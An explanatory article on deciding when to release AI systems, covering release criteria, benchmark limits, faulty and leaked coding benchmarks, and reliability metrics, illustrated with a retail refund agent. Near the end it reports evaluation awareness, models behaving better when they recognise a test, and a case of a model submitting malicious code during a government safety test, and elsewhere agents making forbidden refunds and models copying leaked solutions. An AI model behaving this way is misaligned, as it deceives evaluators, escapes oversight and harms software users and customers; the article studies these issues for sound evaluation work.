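# Deciding When to Release an AI System: Measured Reliability and Benchmark Performance as Evidence

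## What does a release criterion for an AI system contain?

Releasing an AI system means making a particular version of it available to users, who may be a small test group or the whole public. Some developers release a model by publishing its weights, the model's numerical parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. Deployment is the use of a released system in a particular setting, with that setting's own users, software tools and safeguards. Before a release, someone has to judge that the evidence about the system is good enough. A release criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that the system must meet before it is released.

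The evidence comes mostly from tests. Engineers can calculate from theory what load a bridge will carry, but AI developers have no comparable theory. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a field that advances largely through experiments and benchmark performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems, usually by their average rate of success. Mathematical proof that a large model meets its specification is generally out of reach, according to the *Outline* (2025), a plan for a testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Evaluators can usually give only a likelihood that the model meets it.

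### A refund agent that scores 80%

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to handle its returns. An agent is a language model that can use software tools as well as write text. This one can look up orders, talk with customers and pay refunds. Its developer reports a score of 80% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

The figure is realistic. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a database, a set of tools and a written policy to follow. A program then checks that the final state of the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary facts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. By 20 November 2026, the top model in OpenRouter's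 *τ²-Bench* results, which cover the airline tasks of a successor benchmark, had scored 80.0%.

Whether the retailer should release its agent depends first on which 20% of requests it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same average accuracy as one that fails at random. If the refund agent always fails when a customer has paid with two cards, the retailer can send those customers to staff and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures follow no pattern, the retailer can't tell in advance which customers to send to staff.

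The severity of failures matters as much as their frequency. An agent that forgets to quote an amount and an agent that refunds a stranger have each failed one task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. In an invented example, two agents both fail on 20% of requests. Each of the first agent's failures costs $1 of staff time, so its average loss is 20 cents per request. The second agent's failures cost the same, except that one in a hundred costs $2,000, which raises its average loss to about $4.20 per request. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, although the newest models committed fewer violations overall and severe ones were rare.

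Failures in live use can go unnoticed because, unlike a benchmark, a live returns desk has no answer key. Companies often have another language model, a "judge", read the transcripts and mark each one pass or fail. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations and had two people label 120 of them. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and a stronger judge still passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. A retailer relying on a judge that misses such violations could pay forbidden refunds for months without noticing.

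Finally, a release criterion should compare the agent with what it replaces. A 20% failure rate looks poor beside trained staff who get 3% of refunds wrong, but it may be an improvement at two in the morning, when customers would otherwise get no answer. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, recommends that organisations consider viable non-AI alternatives.

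*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines mathematically when a benchmark provides enough evidence for a decision. Let *E* assign to each system the evidence that the benchmark records about it, and let *D* assign the right action, such as "release" or "withhold". The benchmark is complete for the decision exactly when systems with the same evidence always require the same action, so that *D* = *φ* ∘ *E* for some rule *φ*. Two refund agents that both score 80%, one with harmless failures and one that pays strangers, have the same *E* but need a different *D*, so no rule based on the score can separate them. The retailer has to collect new evidence, because further analysis of the scores cannot recover information they don't contain.

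### The parts of a criterion

The retailer wants the agent to be reliable. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of reliability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions. A benchmark average fits this definition badly. It has no time interval, its conditions are those the benchmark's designers chose, and it measures only the requirements that the scoring program checks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation, noting that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, even though the policy requires that confirmation.

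Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operation and documented evidence. For a release decision, it helps to divide these into six parts. The table gives a weak and a strong criterion for the refund agent. The numbers in the strong criterion are invented, and another retailer could justify different ones.

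| Part | Weak criterion | Strong criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is good at customer service | This version of the agent does not pay refunds that the policy forbids or turn down refunds that it allows |
| Measure | Average score on a public benchmark | Share of requests that end in a wrong payment, and share that end in a wrong refusal; staff check each result against the order and the policy |
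| Operating conditions | Those of the benchmark | Chat requests in English for orders under $200, drawn at random from the last three months, with a test copy of the live tools |
| Threshold | 80% | Wrong payments below 1 in 1,000 requests; wrong refusals below 1 in 50 |
| Confidence | None stated | 95% for each threshold |
| If the agent misses it | Nothing stated | Staff approve every refund; any second attempt uses fresh requests |

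The claim has to cover both wrong actions and wrong refusals, because an agent that refuses every refund request never pays a wrong refund but also fails customers who are owed one. Im sorts conversations into four outcomes: a correct action, a missed action, a forbidden action and a correct refusal. NIST (2025), reporting on a pilot programme of AI tests, likewise counts a guardrail as violated both when an application releases prohibited content and when it withholds permitted content. An agent can also fail in how it reaches a result. Pan and colleagues count privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures, regardless of the final answer.

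Operating conditions are the mix of users, requests, tools and environments that the system meets in use. They can change the result greatly. Agents without added safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3% of Im's airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones, so a low rate in retail is not good evidence that an agent can be trusted to sell flights. Even the strong criterion has a weakness here, because past customers were writing to human staff, and people may try things with a machine that they would not try with a clerk.

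The threshold is partly a value judgement. The retailer cannot determine by experiment how many wrong refusals are tolerable, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and precise threshold values to human judgement. Setting a separate threshold for each measure stops a good result on one from making up for a bad result on another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) likewise argues, in general terms, that a high score should be one input to the decision and that the failure of a mandatory control should be enough to block release.

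The criterion includes a confidence level because any test is a sample. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true rate of wrong payments was 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. That guarantee no longer holds if the retailer keeps adjusting the agent and rerunning the same test until it passes, which is why the last row of the table specifies fresh requests. Writing down the consequence of failure beforehand also helps because it is much harder to decide calmly what a missed threshold means on the day before a launch.

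### The system and the job it does

The developer may have measured its 80% on the model alone, but the retailer is releasing a system that also includes the model's instructions, the refund tool, the order database, any spending limit and the staff who take over when the agent stops without finishing the task. Pan and colleagues describe how such a system can fail even when no single part is broken. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it.

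Safeguards can introduce new failures. Im added checks meant to stop forbidden changes before they happened, and found no significant reduction. In the conversations Im traced, the evidence summary sent to the checks omitted the order status and the customer's authentication, so the checks rejected valid requests. A better model would not have fixed this. The retailer therefore needs evidence about the exact configuration it plans to release, and Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes.

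The criterion also depends on whether the system assists a person or automates the task. In assistance, which Rabanser and colleagues call augmentation, a person reviews the output before it takes effect, while in automation the output is the final action. The same refund agent could pay customers directly or draft decisions for a clerk to approve, and a clerk who catches a wrong draft loses only a few seconds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the same group, gives 90% accuracy as a level that may be adequate for assistance but inadequate for automation.

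*READY or Not* (2026) tests an AI agent together with the people who review its outputs. It searches for the oversight policy, the rule that decides which outputs a person reviews, that reaches a required reliability at the lowest operating cost. It then checks the chosen combination of agent and policy on data held back for the purpose. The agent and its reviewers qualify for release together, so the result is not a fixed property of the agent. This seems the right unit to assess in the refund case, provided that the reviewers actually catch the errors the policy sends them.

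### Two errors and who pays for them

The retailer can go wrong by releasing a bad agent or by withholding a good one. Let *L* be the loss from the first mistake, *B* the benefit lost through the second, and *p* the probability, given all the evidence, that the agent is good enough. Releasing is the better bet when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If a bad release would cost $90,000 and a good agent would bring in $10,000 before the next review, the retailer should release the agent only if the probability *p* that it is good is more than 90%. If the two sums are equal, anything over 50% is enough. This *p* is a judgement about one agent, whereas the 95% in the table describes how rarely the test passes a bad one. For a given amount of testing, a stricter criterion lets fewer bad agents through but holds back more good ones, and reducing both errors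 requires more or better evidence.

The formula treats the costs as if they fell on one party, which they rarely do. When the retailer releases a bad agent, it loses the money the agent pays out by mistake, but customers whose valid claims the agent refuses also lose, and they had no say in the release. When the retailer withholds a good agent, customers wait longer and the developer loses a sale. Releasing a bad agent is also the more visible error, because wrongly refused customers complain, while hardly anyone complains about a service that never opened. That may push a cautious manager towards withholding, while competition may push the same manager towards release.

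Part of the decision concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. NIST's framework calls for evidence that this risk stays within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. It also calls for organisations to document the risks left for end users and for companies that buy the system. Documenting these risks makes someone consider, before the launch, the customers whom the system might wrongly refuse, although it does not compensate them.

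### Who decides

Several parties usually make release decisions about the same technology. A developer decides whether to offer a model, often knowing little about how customers will use it. A second company may build the refund agent and decide whether to sell it. The retailer then decides whether to let shoppers use it.

NIST observes in its outline that a model developer understands the model but is unlikely to see how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. The outline's distinction between verification and validation reflects this difference in knowledge. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, which a developer can do alone. Validation establishes that it meets the requirements of its intended use, so it depends on knowing that use. The developer's 80% therefore cannot validate the agent for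 this retailer's returns policy. NIST has since drafted a method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests.

NIST's framework makes an organisation's executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment. Regulators add legal duties that vary by sector and country, and in fields such as medicine they may have to approve a system before its release. A refund agent usually doesn't need such approval, but the company is still responsible for it after release. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed by Pan and colleagues).

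### Evidence, from cheap and early to costly and late

Documentation is the easiest evidence to obtain. It includes the design, the list of permissions and the refund policy as the agent receives it. A reviewer can learn from these documents, before anyone runs the agent, that it has no spending limit, but they reveal little about how it behaves. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates individual released versions of agents from 0 to 7 and records the strength of the evidence separately. Under its rules, no release can score above 2 without evidence from actual runs.

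The next option is automated benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends particularly where time, expertise or resources are short, while noting that they cannot meet every objective. For somewhat more money, the retailer can run each task many times, reword the requests and make the tools fail, which begins to measure reliability as well as average success. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave, takes skilled labour. It can show that a customer can talk the agent into a forbidden refund, but not how often this will happen.

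The retailer can also test the new agent on past customer conversations to estimate how often it would go wrong in use. This requires records that a new service may not have. Trials with users cost even more, but unlike scripted prompts, they involve people who misunderstand the agent, argue with it or believe it when it is wrong.

Different stages of testing can give different results. In a small pilot, NIST tested applications both with fixed prompts and in field testing, where people used them in realistic settings. It used expert annotators' labels to calculate a risk score out of 10 for each type of test. An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 3.58 in field testing, while a meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. An early test can therefore understate or overstate risk, and a retailer that relied on it alone might release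 an agent that is too risky or abandon one that is safe enough.

Records from live operation come last. They involve real customers, real money and enough requests for rare failures to show up, but the retailer can obtain them only by releasing the agent to somebody. A limited release to a few customers provides some of this evidence at a lower risk. Some of the evidence will stop applying if the developer replaces the underlying model or the retailer rewrites its returns policy.

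## What does a benchmark score tell someone deciding on a release?

### What benchmarks do well

Every system attempts the same benchmark tasks, so a retailer can compare refund agents from different companies more easily than it could from each company's own demonstration. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) that evaluating a model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. A trial with customers usually costs more, so developers rerun benchmarks throughout training to compare versions and choose one to release. A major release now comes with about 40 scores. The Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, for example, came with 40 and 43.

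A fixed set of tasks is especially good for catching regressions, where an update makes a system worse. Suppose the developer of the refund agent rewrites its instructions and reruns 500 tasks, and the score falls from 80% to 77%. A three-point drop could be luck, but both versions attempted the same tasks, so the developer can look at the ones whose result changed. If 20 went from pass to fail and only 5 went the other way, luck is unlikely to be the explanation, since 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about once in 250 tries. The developer can also read the 20 new failures to look for the cause.

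Benchmarks can also rule a system out before it harms anyone. If an agent passes only 30% of routine refund tasks with a simulated customer, a company can reject it without testing it on real customers.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which a model's benchmark score varied by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts. Changing the harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model and collects its answers, moved scores by more than 5 points. A comparison of two systems' scores is fair only if both ran under the same set-up.

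### Forty scores and two factors

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so forty scores provide much less evidence than forty independent measurements would. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled just under a quarter of the full table of models and benchmarks. They hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they described each model's strengths with just two factors. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models.

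The first factor is general capability. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it, and ranking the models by it gives much the same order as ranking them by average score. The second factor separates coding and long-document work from web research and competition mathematics.

Their prediction method, BenchPress, first converts percentages to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale,

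predicted score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂),

where the two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error on the hidden ones was 4.6 points. BenchPress also put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

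With known scores from five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error over a model's scorecard fell to 3.93 points. In a harder test, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, and the error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. These three figures understate the prediction error because the calculation counts every known score as a prediction with zero error. If ten of a model's 21 scores are known, almost half of the errors are zero before BenchPress predicts anything. The 4.6-point figure is the safer guide because it covers only hidden scores.

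A developer on a tight budget can therefore run a few benchmarks and estimate the others, at least for a model that resembles earlier ones. For the same reason, a fortieth good score adds little to the case for release. The benchmarks with the weakest link to general capability included a safety benchmark and FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a supplied document. A retailer worried about forbidden refunds would do better to test for them directly than to infer good conduct from a strong model's general results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't suggest dropping benchmarks whose scores they can predict, since running them can still show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test before.

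### When a score settles the decision

A benchmark can't settle a decision when systems with the same evidence need different actions, as with the two refund agents that both scored 80%. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* calls a set of systems with identical evidence a fibre, and calls the fibre mixed when those systems need different actions.

How much a mixed fibre matters depends on the costs. Suppose ten agents all score 80%, but only eight are good enough and the other two pay strangers. As before, each good release gains $10,000 and each bad one loses $90,000. Releasing all ten would gain $80,000 and lose $180,000, so a retailer with only the score should release none. A further test that identified the two bad agents would let the retailer release the other eight, so it would be worth up to $8,000 for each of the ten agents tested.

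The paper tests the idea on chemicals and materials, where researchers already know the right answers. Tox21 is a collection of lab results on the toxicity of chemical compounds. The researchers used seven of its tests as the benchmark. The decision was the result of an eighth test, which measures a cell-stress response involving the protein p53. They counted 97.9% of the fibres as mixed.

A replay of the decision on compounds held back from the analysis compared two policies. The first followed the majority of known compounds with the same seven test results, and was wrong on 1.19% of the held-back compounds. The second, more cautious policy allowed an immediate decision only if at least 50 known compounds shared the pattern and all of them agreed, and otherwise required the eighth test. Its error rate was 0.027%. In JARVIS, a database of materials, the evidence was a model's prediction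 of formation energy, but the decision concerned a different property, the band gap, which affects how a material conducts electricity. The false-decision rate was 20.3% under the majority policy and 0.128% under the cautious one.

These reductions are less impressive than they look because the cautious policy decided only 0.66% of the Tox21 compounds and 2.46% of the JARVIS materials from the benchmark evidence. It ordered the missing measurement for all the others, and errors are rare when a policy can look up the answer. The replays are better evidence of how few cases the original measurements could settle with near certainty.

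The Tox21 result also shows a limit of the formal condition. Almost every fibre was mixed, but the exceptions were so rare that following the majority was wrong only about once in 84 cases. By the paper's calculation, the extra Tox21 test was worth running only if it cost less than 1.18% of what a false decision cost. The threshold for JARVIS was 20.7%. Some ambiguity is acceptable in a release decision if mistakes cost little, but one bad refund agent in 84 might still be too many for a retailer that stands to lose $90,000.

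The choice of extra evidence made a large difference. In another JARVIS replay, a second way of calculating the band gap settled 72.0% of cases, with false decisions in 0.54% of all cases. A measurement resembling the original benchmark settled 15.1%, with 3.69% false decisions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the better measurement had a 0.98 correlation with the answer. Still, it suggests that a retailer with a good general score should test payments and permissions next, since BenchPress could probably have predicted the result of another general benchmark.

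### Sampling error

Even a perfectly relevant benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks. If a system passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. On 50 tasks, the number of airline tasks in τ-bench, the margin is about 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

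The margin applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the tasks in the benchmark. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions. It is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, so an evaluator can estimate it as precisely as they like by repeating the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. Repeating the test improves this estimate only up to a point, because the choice of questions remains a source of error. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* (2026) points out in its summary of the work.

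Someone deciding on a release nearly always needs to know a model's generalised accuracy. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, reported in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that its model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, against 50.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. That set has 100 tasks, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. With so few tasks and scores near 50%, the margin of error for each model can reach 10 points. The two models could therefore be equally good, or either could be considerably better.

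To get more information from the same number of tasks, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the log-odds that model *i* answers question *j* correctly are

log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *P*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ,

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty, treated as a random draw from a wider population of questions. The researchers applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower margins. The price is a set of extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, although evaluators can partly check these against the data.

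The method can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Their answers to word problems about small tables were fairly consistent from run to run, but some problems were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their answers to the same question changed more often. An operator could send the hard table problems to a person, but would have more trouble deciding which logic questions to send.

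Generalised accuracy measures how well the agent answers questions similar to those in the benchmark. A margin of 3.5 points does not account for any difference between those questions and the requests the agent will get from a retailer's customers, and no statistical method can remove that difference.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can lose its value. The benchmark contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier set. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified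 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the set. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

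The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that were difficult for o3. It found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't audit. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 5% to 10%. Even so, the best score was already 80.9%, and faulty problems could account for most of the remaining 19 points. A developer trying to raise its score further might mainly be teaching its model to guess function names.

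The answers had also leaked, because the problems and their solutions come from public code, which AI developers use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some problems. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel, because a model that has memorised the original solution can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

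OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken tasks even if it passed every sound one. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

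Better models make auditing cheaper. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Experts can also write new tasks and keep them private, an approach OpenAI now favours, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping the questions secret and renewing them regularly, while publishing the procedures for writing and checking them and putting the benchmark under independent governance. A single retailer would get much of the same protection from a few hundred of its own past cases, if it never published them.

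### Benchmarks that have become too easy

A benchmark can become less useful for comparing models even if its questions never leak. In Cognition's comparison of coding models, SWE-2 led on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, with 92.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 89.9% and Grok 4.6 with 88.4%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, SWE-2 27.3% and Grok 4.6 20.3%. Anyone choosing by the older test would have picked SWE-2, which scored less than half as high as GPT-6 Astra on the harder one.

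Esposito and Zhang express the problem in a formula. The power of a question to separate one leading model from another is

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models and *z*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the question has leaked or developers have tailored their models to it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches capability. Questions that every model passes provide no information about which is better, and neither do questions that every model fails. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more to write. Their formula is a theoretical model and makes no estimate of how fast a particular benchmark will decline.

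An easy benchmark can still inform a release decision. If every good refund agent passes a set of basic tasks, a new version that fails several of them has a serious problem. The retailer can keep these tasks to catch regressions and use harder ones to choose between candidates.

### Scores and what users need

Programmers want more from a fix than for it to pass the hidden tests. On open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the shared code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written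 fixes, so METR reported the models' results relative to that rate.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. The models' average success rate was about 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. Some rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work. It adds that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The gap exists because automatic tests leave out much of what a maintainer checks. That is still true, though the size of the gap may well have changed, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

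FrontierCode's score is meant to reflect the maintainer's judgement. Maintainers write the grading criteria, which cover correctness, damage to existing functions, tidiness and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version with larger tasks, more kinds of work and stricter standards. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero however good the rest is. The retailer could grade its agent the same way and give no credit for a polite, efficient conversation that ended in a forbidden refund.

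| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from under 8 points to almost 22, and Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Because the tasks and the standards changed together, the table can't show which change widened the gap. But a company choosing a coding model could reach a different conclusion a few months later with a new version of the same benchmark.

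Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and finds recurring weaknesses in how they define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. It concludes that these weaknesses undermine the claims based on the results. A retailer can make a small check of its own by reading 50 conversations that were scored as passes and asking whether its staff would have been satisfied with each. In medicine, too, a high exam score need not mean better outcomes for patients.

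### Models that recognise a test

Benchmark scores may also mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently in tests than in use. This matters most for tests of misconduct, because a model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would with real users.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario with other models. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at spotting tests, and the lower attack rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each change contributed.

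A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r* its rate of misconduct in those runs and *s* its rate in the others. The evaluator observes

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises 80% of its test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If an evaluator observes misconduct in 2% of all runs, the rate in the remaining runs is 10%. In practice, the share of tests a model recognises is hard to measure, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it suspects nothing may also differ in other ways, for example by offering less opportunity for misconduct.

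Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for instance by replaying real conversations. They can also report how often a model mentions being tested alongside its rate of misconduct, so that readers don't mistake a fall in misconduct for an improvement when mentions of testing have risen. Recognising a test doesn't give the refund agent a skill it lacks, so the problem is smaller when a benchmark measures whether the agent can find the right order than when it measures whether the agent obeys a limit it could break.

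### Using the score in the decision

Suppose the retailer has three candidate agents, which score 62%, 79% and 81% on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench. It can reasonably drop the agent that scored 62%, after reading enough of its failures to make sure that the tests were fair. Faulty tests can fail a good system. The scores give no good reason to prefer the 81% agent to the 79% agent, because the margin of error on each is about 7 points. The retailer should test both on its own past requests.

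The 81% score can support a claim about average success on tasks like those in the benchmark, with the same tools and the same kind of simulated customer. It can't show that the agent meets the retailer's release criterion of wrong payments in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. Counting wrong payments directly across the benchmark's 115 tasks wouldn't show this either, because an agent that made them in 1 request out of 100, ten times the limit, would still have almost a one-in-three chance of making none.

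## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

### Two agents with the same average

Most benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each task, so they don't show whether an agent would pass the same tasks again. Suppose the retailer gives two refund agents the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have an accuracy, or average success rate, of 70%.

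Running every task several times separates the two agents. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this purpose with τ-bench. Their pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of *k* independent attempts. With *T* tasks, and a chance *p*ₜ of success on task *t*,

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜᵏ.

Agent A's pass^5 is 70% because it solves the same 70 tasks every time. Agent B's is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Pass@k looks similar but is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. Agent B's pass@5 is 99.8%, compared with 70% for agent A. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. The retailer can't easily take back wrong refunds, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

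Rabanser and colleagues measure the same difference with outcome consistency:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²,

where *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Over a very large number of runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B would score (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. These are the two extremes for an agent with 70% accuracy, and most real agents fall somewhere between them.

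### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in a paper by Rabanser and colleagues, which is the most complete attempt so far to measure the reliability of AI agents. They looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often the system breaks a rule and how much harm results. The framework doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

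Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are from run to run |
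| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy when the request has new wording, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success rate |
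| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Closeness of each confidence rating to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

*R* = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1).

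Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its normal accuracy. If a refund agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently, its prompt robustness is 0.9. A weak agent can score as well as a strong one if it loses no larger a share of its accuracy.

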